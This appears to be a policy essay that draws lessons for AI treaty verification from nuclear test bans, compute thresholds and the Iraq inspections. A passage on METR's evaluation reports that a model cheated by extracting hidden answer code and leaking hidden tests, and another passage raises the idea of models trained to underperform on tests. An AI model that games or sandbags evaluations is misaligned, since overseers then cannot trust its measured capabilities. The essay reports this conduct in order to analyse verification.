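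A penalty that high also falls on honest states. At a 60 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a compliant state facing a penalty of 3 would admit inspectors unless the visit harmed its security by more than 2.8. A state that expected more harm than that, perhaps because it runs a military system on the same chips, would refuse and accept the punishment. The treaty can punish that refusal as a breach in itself, without finding that the state has the forbidden capability. It can also require both sides to try another way of answering the question first, as the chemical convention does. Inspectors might, for example, re-run a sample of the disputed work on machines that never leave the state's own building. If a state turned down every such offer, its claim to be protecting an unrelated secret would be much weaker.

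## What if the treaty accepts a margin of uncertainty?

The parties to a treaty can also agree in advance how much doubt to accept, by setting a limit and an uncertainty band around it. A reading inside the band does not count as a violation but starts talks, in which one side asks for an explanation and the other offers data or access. Only a reading beyond the band supports an accusation. Talks give the verifier a third choice in doubtful cases, where the threshold formula allowed only accusing a state or accepting it. The drawback is that a state can exceed the limit by some amount without penalty, so the width of the band matters a great deal.

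No AI agreement has accepted a margin of uncertainty. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted one for nuclear tests and argued about the result for much of the 1980s.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would stay unexplained unless inspectors visited the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators. Moscow also had to consider that inspectors might spy.

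Even seven inspections a year would have left plenty of doubt. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked events at random. Seven inspections would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the test, and three would have about a 4 per cent chance. Over five years with one secret test each year, the chance of finding at least one would be 41 per cent with seven inspections a year and 20 per cent with three. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but most events would still go unexamined.

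The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Some underground tests then did spread debris across borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, both superpowers avoided public criticism over these possible breaches. In practice, they allowed a tolerance that the treaty did not mention.

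### A limit with room for mistakes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 put at least part of a tolerance in writing. It prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned at 150 kilotons might come out at 160. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, records that Soviet negotiators raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974. By June, President Nixon's instructions in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* allowed U.S. negotiators to accept up to two slight, unintended breaches a year.

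The final understanding took the same approach. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be a violation, but they would be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States also told the Soviet Union that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

The understanding limited the number of tolerable breaches but not their size. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, learned of it only in 1976. In a memo to the White House that year, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, he called it "too loose" and asked for much tighter criteria that the Soviet Union would formally accept, but he did not get them. Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, decided in another memo, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, that the American ambassador should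 not commit the country to any permitted size of breach and that the United States would go on testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons. If designers aim at exactly 150 kilotons and err equally often in both directions, half of those tests exceed the limit.

A second, more important gap was that the understanding covered the designers' uncertainty about their own bombs but not the uncertainty of a foreign government trying to measure them from thousands of kilometres away.

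### Measuring a bomb from another continent

Larger underground explosions produce stronger seismic waves. Analysts use explosions of known yield to work out how wave strength relates to yield, then apply that relationship to foreign tests. In the 1980s, officials usually described the error of this method as a factor of two. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that this means the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate 95 per cent of the time. For an explosion measured at 150 kilotons, the range is 75 to 300 kilotons.

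The Defense Department told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could be as large as 300, twice the legal limit. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. If the Soviet Union tested at 300 kilotons, the chance of a reading of 150 or less would be under 1 in 40, and the chance of three such tests all reading that low would be about 1 in 64,000.

But a cheating state can get away with a reading above 150 kilotons if the other side attributes it to error, as the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged. Suppose the verifier accuses a state when any reading exceeds 225 kilotons. The table shows how this rule performs with instruments of different accuracy, assuming that errors are random and independent.

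| Error of the instruments | Chance that one test at 150 kilotons reads above 225 | Chance of at least one such reading in 20 tests | Chance that one test at 300 kilotons reads above 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 12% | 92% | 80% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.3% | 37% | 92% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.1% | 2% | 99% |

With the least accurate instruments, a state that tests 20 times right at the limit is almost certain to face an accusation. Better instruments reduce both false accusations and missed violations, while moving the threshold for an accusation would reduce one and increase the other.

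The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcing the 150-kiloton limit to policing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where officers ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but give a ticket above 65. By that standard, it suggested, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. This threshold is sensible only if the measurements are accurate. With an error of a factor of 1.3, about 4 per cent of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would read above 190, compared with about a quarter if the error were a factor of two.

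### The "likely violation"

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The yield estimates behind such charges had a systematic error. Analysts had calibrated their method mostly on tests in Nevada, where hot, partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American bomb of the same yield unless analysts corrected for the difference. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed poor corrections for overestimated yields and "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating".

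The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many were above the limit. Two states that tested up to the limit without exceeding it would produce this pattern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear case of a violation of the test ban treaties.

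Whether a state can use the band to cheat also depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A random error is unpredictable, so a state that tests at 250 kilotons and hopes for a low reading may get one of 400. A systematic error is the same every time, so a state can exploit it if it knows the error is in its favour. In the Soviet case, the systematic error worked against the inspected state.

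### Calibration and the 1990 protocol

To correct a systematic error in seismic estimates, the two sides measured explosions whose yield both could check. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one test at each country's site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Analysts could then compare the seismic reading with a yield they trusted.

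The two governments agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, as van der Vink and Paine recount, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments made ratification possible.

The new protocol kept the limit at 150 kilotons, but it let each side use the close-in method on any test the other planned above 50 kilotons and carry out on-site inspections of any test planned above 35. A state that wanted to test at 200 kilotons could therefore no longer rely on the uncertainty near 150. It would have to either host foreign instruments that could measure the excess, or declare a test below 35 kilotons and hope that nobody noticed an explosion nearly six times as large. Even instruments with an error of a factor of two would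 almost always detect that difference.

### Nitze's standard

Calibration can narrow the margin of uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how wide a margin is acceptable. American officials accepted an error of roughly a factor of 2.5 in 1974 (by the measure used later), but by 1987 they wanted a factor of 1.3, which was also what CORRTEX could achieve.

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator and adviser to Reagan, is the person most closely associated with a better standard, effective verification, which the administration applied to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defines it as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". Violations too small to matter may go undetected. Nitze told senators that no regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden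 no missiles, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of the hearing. But he argued that hiding a force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and that the hidden missiles would become less reliable because the Soviet Union could not test them in flight.

Nitze's standard separates whether an act is illegal from how much it matters. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but it could have done little to help shoot down American missiles. A verification system that took some time to find such a radar could still be effective under this standard.

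It also gives a way to calculate the band. Let L be the treaty limit, D the level at which a violation becomes dangerous, and u the error factor of the measurement. To avoid accusing compliant states, the verifier should accuse only above u × L. For a state at the dangerous level to produce a reading above that line, D has to be at least u times higher again. So the limit must satisfy:

L ≤ D / u²

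With an error of a factor of two, the limit can be at most a quarter of the dangerous level. With a factor of 1.3, it can be about 59 per cent. Each kind of mistake then happens about once in 40 readings. If the dangerous activity grows by a factor g while the other side responds, the limit has to be lower still, at D / (g × u²), where D is the dangerous level and u is the error factor.

Part of Nitze's reassurance does not apply to AI. A hidden missile becomes less reliable each year if nobody may test-launch it, but the owner of a hidden AI model can test it indoors every day and improve it.

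### How wide is a reading of an AI model?

A recent attempt to measure one leading model shows what u might be for AI. In June 2026, METR, an American organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task.

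The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same test software, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
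|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If a treaty had set a ceiling of 40 hours, the same model, tested by the same people in the same month, would be well below the ceiling or far above it, depending on the scoring rule. If time horizons doubled every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours would equal about 11 months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours about 18 months.

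The parties could easily remove part of this disagreement by agreeing on the scoring rule before testing, much as the superpowers calibrated their test sites. Otherwise a state whose model scored too high would have an incentive to claim that the model had cheated on the tasks it passed. But agreeing on a rule doesn't settle which score reflects the danger, because a model that gets its answers by breaking into the test software has failed the task but has also shown some skill at hacking.

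Even with METR's usual rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. That is an eightfold range, compared with a fourfold range for the seismic readings that caused so much trouble. The upper end is about 3.5 times the central estimate. With u at 3.5, the ceiling would have to be about a twelfth of the dangerous level, so if the danger began at 400 hours, the treaty would have to ban everything above about 33. With u at 6.3, the ratio of 71 to 11.3, the ceiling would fall to about 10 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it even on the lowest of its three estimates. A band wide enough for the present measurements would therefore outlaw models that companies already have.

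METR used other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, rather than its own number, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems on software and research tasks. Treaty consultations could likewise bring in other evidence when a reading is ambiguous. However, METR's extra evidence came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR states that this review changed none of its conclusions, but a government would want stronger assurance from a rival.

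### A buffer in computing power

Inspectors can measure computing power much more accurately than capability, so a treaty could base the band on computing power instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement does this by requiring approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and banning those above 10^24.

The hundredfold gap between the lines works like the zone between 35 and 150 kilotons. Even if an honest operator's count left out a third of the operations, an unmonitored run would use at most 1.5 × 10^22, still far below the ban. To exceed the ban while avoiding monitors, an operator would have to hide more than 99 per cent of its operations. Soviet negotiators had suggested a similar structure in 1974, with a quota between an upper and a lower threshold, and Washington told its negotiators to oppose it.

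The draft puts its margin below the limit, whereas the 1974 understanding put it above, so a 160-kiloton test was a breach that the parties agreed to forgive. Under the draft, a run of 5 × 10^23 operations falls in the monitored zone and breaks no rule if the state has approval. Inspectors can therefore ask about it without alleging a violation, which makes talks much easier to start. But monitors also see many harmless projects, each of which exposes some commercial or military secrets.

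According to Scher and colleagues, the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would already forbid training equivalent models from scratch by the same methods. A government could accept the two-line design but want both lines set much higher.

### Will states use the whole band?

A state that knows it may exceed the limit by 20 per cent has a reason to do so, and the top of the margin then becomes the real limit. The American record supports this worry. Scowcroft's memo set design yields at the top of what the treaty allowed, and the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that any country would test up to the limit.

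In nuclear testing, a long series of readings can reveal small excesses. If a state tests at 170 kilotons when the limit is 150, and readings can be off by a factor of two, one reading is almost no evidence of a violation. But if the errors are random, the average of 100 readings will usually fall within about 3.5 per cent of the true yield, which is close enough to detect an excess of 13 per cent. Researchers examined the whole distribution of Soviet tests in this way and concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The method depends on calibration, because averaging does not remove a systematic error.

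Accepting a margin of uncertainty works much less well for AI. A verifier will not have 100 comparable readings of one state's models, and the errors that matter most are systematic. A weak prompt from the evaluators makes every result too low, and so does a state training its model to underperform, in which case the state chooses the size of the error.

The nuclear equivalent of such underperformance was muffling, in which a state explodes a bomb in a large underground cavity to reduce the seismic signal. American experts thought this was feasible in salt for explosions below about 10 kilotons. They proposed leaving less room for muffling rather than widening the band. Under a low limit, states would test only at specified sites and below the water table, accept seismic stations across their territory, and give notice of large industrial explosions.

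For AI, a treaty could specify the test software and the scoring rule, and require access to train the model further, because further training recovered hidden abilities in the UK audit. Daley recommends joint testing by government agencies, companies and independent scientists before negotiating positions become fixed. Both sides could, for instance, measure the same openly available model and compare results. This would expose differences between their methods, but not an ability that a state had hidden in its own model. A margin around a test score is therefore safe only where the verifier has deep access, and a margin around a count of operations is safer.

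### When methods improve and the line stays still

Counting operations also has a weakness, because a given amount of computing produces more ability over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for any given ability by two-thirds each year. After about 4.2 years, a run of 10^22 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today. That would eliminate the whole buffer, and developers could reach the originally forbidden level with runs that nobody monitors.

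*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several other ways around a fixed line:

- A developer can let a finished model do more computing each time it answers, which can raise its abilities without any further training.
- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and get similar abilities for much less computing.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing that the original training took.

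The draft's lower threshold would cover some of this. One per cent of the computing behind gpt-oss-120B is 5 × 10^22 operations, which falls in the monitored zone, but a fine-tuning run a tenth of that size would fall below it.

The usual remedy is to reset the threshold periodically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use capability tests to recalibrate a computing threshold, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is a modest and sensible use of the tests, because a test that can't prove one model harmless may still show that models trained with 10^23 operations now do what models trained with 10^24 did two years ago. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would tighten limits if small systems prove more dangerous than expected and loosen them if oversight works well or safeguards reduce the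 danger.

The less often the treaty resets the line, the more drift the band must absorb. If computing needs fall to a third each year, the line drifts by a factor of 3 between yearly reviews and by a factor of 27 between reviews three years apart. The earlier calculation then applies, with drift replacing growth during the response.

The Office of Technology Assessment also proposed a limit on nuclear tests that would change over time. The superpowers could begin at 10 kilotons, build a network designed to detect much smaller explosions, and lower the limit as they learned what the network could do. A delay in lowering that limit would only have postponed an improvement, but an AI treaty has to lower its limit just to keep the same protection, so each delay weakens it.

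Delay is likely because the parties have to agree on each change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that nothing would stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a new limit on them, so states would have to renegotiate continuously. The state with the most efficient methods gains most from an old line and also knows best how outdated it is. The treaty could reverse this incentive to delay by lowering the line by a fixed factor every year unless the parties vote to keep it. A state that wanted the higher line would then have to persuade the others, probably by showing them what its methods can do, which it may prefer to keep secret.

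Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. If these restrictions worked, the lines would need resetting less often. But a few people with a modest number of chips can do some of this research, and inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a large data centre. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. None of these measures deals fully with extra computing at the time of use, which a limit on training does not count. Daley therefore regards training computation as a useful warning sign for the near term rather than a permanent substitute for measuring ability.

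### When small excesses add up

Small breaches can add up over time if each one is tolerated. One or two slight breaches a year between the signing of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its entry into force would have added up to as many as 32 tests above the limit, none of which would have counted as a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a state could deliberately exceed the limit once or twice and claim it was an accident. It advised setting the limit where slightly larger tests would not be especially valuable, so that a state would gain little by cheating this way. This advice is hard to follow for AI because nobody knows at what scale new abilities will appear.

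An early remedy was the American promise to review every breach for signs of a general attempt to exceed the limit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker similarly extended Nitze's standard, saying that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. A treaty can make this exact by setting a wide margin for any single reading and a narrow one for the total. It might, for example, excuse a training run 20 per cent over its approved size but require talks once a state's excesses over three years added up to 50 per cent.

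Computing adds a complication, because one training run can continue where another stopped. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^21 operations, save it, and start the next run from it. After 120 such runs, the model would have received 1.08 × 10^24 operations, which is above the ban's threshold, although no single run reached the monitored zone. Splitting one large run between companies or countries creates a similar problem, which Daley lists among the questions negotiators would have to settle.

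The remedy is to count all the operations used to train a model and its ancestors, whoever performed them. Developers would have to keep records even of runs too small to need approval, including where the starting model came from, and inspectors could check a sample. Runs below the lower threshold would therefore be less free of oversight than they appear. The count would still miss distillation unless the treaty also added some of the computing behind the larger model to the smaller model's total, and the parties would have to negotiate that share.

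## What do false accusations and lasting suspicion cost?

Any account of a state's past activities has gaps, so a treaty needs a rule for interpreting them. From 1991 to 2003, the UN Security Council held the gaps in Iraq's accounts against it. This is the fullest test so far of a presumption of guilt, and Iraq turned out not to have the weapons it was accused of having.

### The rule Iraq lived under

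Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and invaded Kuwait in 1990. After an American-led coalition drove its army out, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any material for nuclear weapons, and it had to let international inspectors remove or destroy them. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The ban on buying Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met all these requirements. Most people involved expected this to take a year at most, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

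Friend's *After Non-Detection, What?* (2003), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that UNSCOM destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agent. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed other weapons, along with most of the records, with no inspectors present. Iraqi officials later explained that the weapons would have prolonged the inspections, but destroying them in secret prolonged the inspections by years.

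Iraq also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence forced it to admit to the programme. In August of that year Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan, and further disclosures followed. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors from then on increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left.

The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues were unresolved when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Nearly all the open questions concerned chemical and biological weapons and missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of Iraq's forbidden programmes was gone but that important issues remained.

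In November 2002 the Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". It declared Iraq already in breach, demanded a complete declaration of its weapons programs within 30 days, and gave inspectors access to any site and private interviews with anyone. Any false statement or omission, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Iraq submitted some 12,000 pages and declared no banned weapons. A state hiding such weapons would have declared the same, so the inspectors could not tell from the declaration whether Iraq had any.

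### How a gap in the books became a suspected stockpile

The inspectors relied on material accounting. They took what Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had used, lost or verifiably destroyed, and listed the remainder as unaccounted for.

In January 2003, Hans Blix, the former IAEA head who now ran UNMOVIC, told the Security Council about a gap in Iraq's accounting for its chemical bombs (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. The difference between two large, uncertain numbers includes the errors in both, so there would be no missing bombs if wartime clerks had failed to record a third of those used.

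Iraq's anthrax was even harder to account for. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres and poured them into the ground in 1991. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq could have made about 24,000 litres, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. Early in 2003 Iraq offered to measure the anthrax in the soil. Even a perfect measurement would have shown only how much Iraq had destroyed, and Iraq would still have had to prove that it never made more.

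Iraqi officials asked the inspectors to presume them innocent. Blix replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that forbidden weapons existed nor that they didn't, and that "Presumptions do not solve the problem". He was neutral about the facts, but the rule he worked under still put the burden of proof on Iraq. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, he warned against jumping to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but said the possibility was "not excluded" and that finding the missing evidence was not the inspectors' task.

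### Two weeks in March

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) sorted about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and listed what Iraq could do to settle each cluster. The Security Council had asked in 1999 for tasks that were "clearly defined and precise", which UNMOVIC understood as protecting Iraq from new demands each time it met the old ones. UNMOVIC also admitted that it is much easier to describe an open issue than to describe how to close it.

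The next day, in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*, Blix reported that Iraq had begun to move faster. It had destroyed 34 missiles that exceeded the range limit. It was also digging up a site where it said it had destroyed bombs in 1991, and had recovered eight complete bombs so far. He thought the key remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the same meeting that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were probably for rockets and not for enriching uranium.

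Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, answered that the Council "must not allow Iraq to shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors". According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, he thought the question was whether Iraq had made the basic decision to disarm, not how many questions remained unanswered. He saw small, grudging steps taken under threat of force.

Powell was right that the resolutions put the burden of proof on Iraq, and twelve years of Iraqi lies gave him good grounds for suspicion. But an innocent Iraq could hardly have passed his test. He wanted a change of heart, which Iraq could best have shown by handing over weapons it did not have.

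UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites when its inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The list of unresolved issues was no shorter than when they started.

Those inspections should still have reduced suspicion. Suppose a government was 90 per cent sure in November 2002 that Iraq had weapons, and that each four-month round of inspections had a 60 per cent chance of finding them if they existed (both figures are invented). One round that finds nothing lowers its confidence to 78 per cent, a second to 59 and a third to 37, if the rounds are independent. At 78 per cent, going to war does less expected harm than holding back if leaving Iraq armed would be at least 28 per cent as bad as a needless war. At 37 per cent, leaving it armed would have to be at least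 1.7 times as bad for war to do less expected harm.

Intelligence agencies and defectors had also suggested many of the sites, so every empty building was evidence against those sources. The counterargument was that waiting had drawbacks. Friend notes that Iraq was cooperating because hundreds of thousands of troops were on its border, and they could not stay there forever.

### What the search found, and whether the inspectors had been right

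In *The Importance of Inspections* (2004), Blix said that even in March 2003 UNMOVIC could not rule out that the missing weapons existed. He did not conclude that there were none until the end of May. By then the occupying armies had questioned large numbers of Iraqi scientists, officials and soldiers and offered rewards for tips, but had received no leads.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search team, published its final report in the autumn of 2004. It found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, that there was no credible sign it had resumed production, and that its nuclear programme had also ended in 1991. The group did find some old chemical shells from before 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

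Blix said afterwards that "the inspectors at least did not get it wrong". Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, calls the inspections a striking international success in *WMD and the United Nations* (2004). She points out that UNSCOM cost $25 million to $30 million a year, while the American-led search cost about $900 million in its first year. UNMOVIC also credits the inspectors with deterrence. Iraq abandoned some hidden missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed forbidden missile work only in the years when the inspectors were away.

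Some verification specialists think this credits the inspectors with a finding they never made. UNMOVIC reported that it had found no weapons, not that Iraq had none. Inspectors also missed the centrifuge parts and blueprints for enriching uranium that a scientist kept buried in his garden for twelve years, until he handed them over to the Americans. Mathews correctly notes that UNSCOM uncovered the biological programme four months before Kamel defected, but in July 1995 Iraq was still denying that it had put germs into weapons. UNMOVIC could also go anywhere at any time, with an army waiting across the border, and no treaty gives inspectors that.

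Inspections kept Iraq weak and would probably have continued to do so. But the specialists' point matters for the burden of proof because the resolutions required someone to certify that Iraq had no banned weapons, and no amount of good inspection would have made that possible.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Friend considers the theory that Saddam put up with sanctions and bombing because he was bluffing. On this theory, he had lost most of his weapons to UNSCOM and poor storage, but left it unclear whether he was still armed because uncertainty was an easy way to deter enemies. Saddam supported part of this after his capture, when he told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what America would do if he kept the inspectors out.

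The bluff can't be the whole explanation, because by December 2002 Iraq was telling everyone, including Iran, that it had no such weapons, and was opening its palaces to inspectors. Three other things stood in Iraq's way.

Iraq believed that inspections served its enemies, and complained that UNSCOM was more interested in collecting intelligence than in disarmament. In January 1999, American newspapers cited US officials as saying that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. The Iraqi government feared coups and assassination, so showing inspectors its security services and presidential sites was dangerous whether or not it had weapons.

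Iraq also doubted that compliance would end the sanctions. U.S. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted sanctions lifted once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. A state that expects the same punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply.

By the time Iraq wanted to prove its case, it had destroyed the proof. Its early false declarations also made it almost impossible for later true ones to convince anybody, as UNMOVIC observes. In February 2003 Iraq gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical stocks in 1991. Blix naturally inferred that a state able to remember who was there must also have written down how much they destroyed.

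### South Africa and Kumchang-ri

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but did not admit to the bombs until March 1993. It then let IAEA inspectors go where they asked, talk to former staff and read its enrichment plant's operating records. The inspectors compared the uranium the plant could have produced with the uranium South Africa handed over, worked through the discrepancies, and accepted the declaration.

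South Africa had shredded its bomb designs before the announcement, but the daily logs of its enrichment plant survived. Those were evidently the records that mattered, because they showed how many bombs there had been and blueprints would not have. It also helped that uranium can be weighed, that the government had given up its bombs by choice and wanted the world to know, and that few governments had any interest in doubting it. In February 2003 a South African delegation went to Baghdad to explain how this had worked, and about five weeks before the invasion Iraq accepted an offer of further talks.

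In North Korea's case, a specific accusation was tested by a specific check. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had spotted a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, some 40 kilometres from the country's plutonium reactor. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze that reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and a hidden second plutonium reactor would have ended the deal. North Korea denied the accusation and at one point asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. The US Congress made funding for the fuel oil conditional on settling the question.

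The two governments agreed on terms in March 1999. American teams, rather than IAEA inspectors, would visit in May 1999 and again in May 2000, with further visits possible after that. Washington denied that it was paying for access, but it announced food shipments and a potato-growing project around the same time. The first team found a large network of tunnels, mostly empty and unfinished. The State Department concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant and was the wrong shape for a plutonium reactor, but said it could not rule out some other nuclear use. The second visit found nothing new.

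The empty tunnel did not quite prove the negative, but it was enough because the accusation was narrow. A reactor needs a chamber of a certain size, and anyone could see that the tunnel didn't have one. The visit could not show what was happening in the rest of the country. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant.

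### Good standing, or prove a negative?

In the summer and autumn of 2003, while the search in Iraq was still finding nothing, Michael Friend, a former US Defense Department official, questioned who should bear the burden of proof. Treaties had traditionally left it on the inspectors, and diplomats accepted an absence of proof as compliance even when many of them suspected cheating. Friend asked whether this could continue. Should states stay in good standing until someone catches them, or should states whose behaviour shows "substantial ambiguities" have to prove a negative, or at least meet a higher standard?

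Friend leans towards the higher standard. He thinks judgements about a government's intentions are too subjective a basis for rules, but he sees a failure to dispel reasonable doubt differently. He wants everyone to agree in advance on stricter duties for states of concern, with a legal presumption that action is necessary, so that the Security Council does not have to improvise each time. He also notes that pressure works only on states that have already accepted obligations. Sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests faded quickly, partly because neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had joined, and it came under real pressure.

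He lists the objections himself. Someone would have to write the criteria, the Council would still have to agree to apply them, and accusers would bring secret evidence of the kind Powell had just presented. The United States would probably not want such a standard applied to its own biological defence work.

UNMOVIC drew close to the opposite lesson from the same events, writing in its retrospective that "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." The two positions can be brought closer together if the trigger is a state's conduct. A state that blocks a site, falsifies a declaration or burns its records has chosen to do something that inspectors can identify, but a state whose records leave 6,500 bombs unaccounted for may have done nothing of the kind. Friend's word "ambiguities" covers both cases, and for AI it would cover every state with a large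 data centre.

### The bill

The costs of a false accusation fall on different people, which is one reason why governments weigh them so differently.

| Cost | Who pays | In the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| War | The accused population, and the attacker's soldiers and taxpayers | Well over 100,000 Iraqi dead, and about a quarter of a trillion dollars by early 2004 |
| Sanctions | Mostly the accused state's population | Nearly 13 years of restrictions on Iraq's trade |
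| Spent credibility | The accuser, and everyone who relies on its warnings | Asian governments doubted American reports on North Korea's warheads |
| Lost incentive to comply | All parties to the agreement | Suspected states had less reason to admit inspectors |
| An excuse to race | Rivals and neighbours | North Korea cited Iraq as a reason to arm |

Mathews' figures imply that the money spent on the war would have paid for more than 8,000 years of UNSCOM inspections. The harm done by sanctions is more disputed. Blix speaks of a "severe toll", but later surveys did not support the most widely quoted estimates of child deaths.

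When an accuser loses credibility, the next violation is more likely to be missed. In the earlier example, an alarm from an inspection with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raised suspicion from 5 per cent to about 39 per cent. If other governments come to think that the accuser would raise the same alarm about 30 per cent of innocent states, the alarm raises their suspicion to only about 9.5 per cent. Friend reports that East Asian governments were sceptical when American officials told them in 2003 that North Korea might be learning to make small warheads. North Korea tested a bomb three years later.

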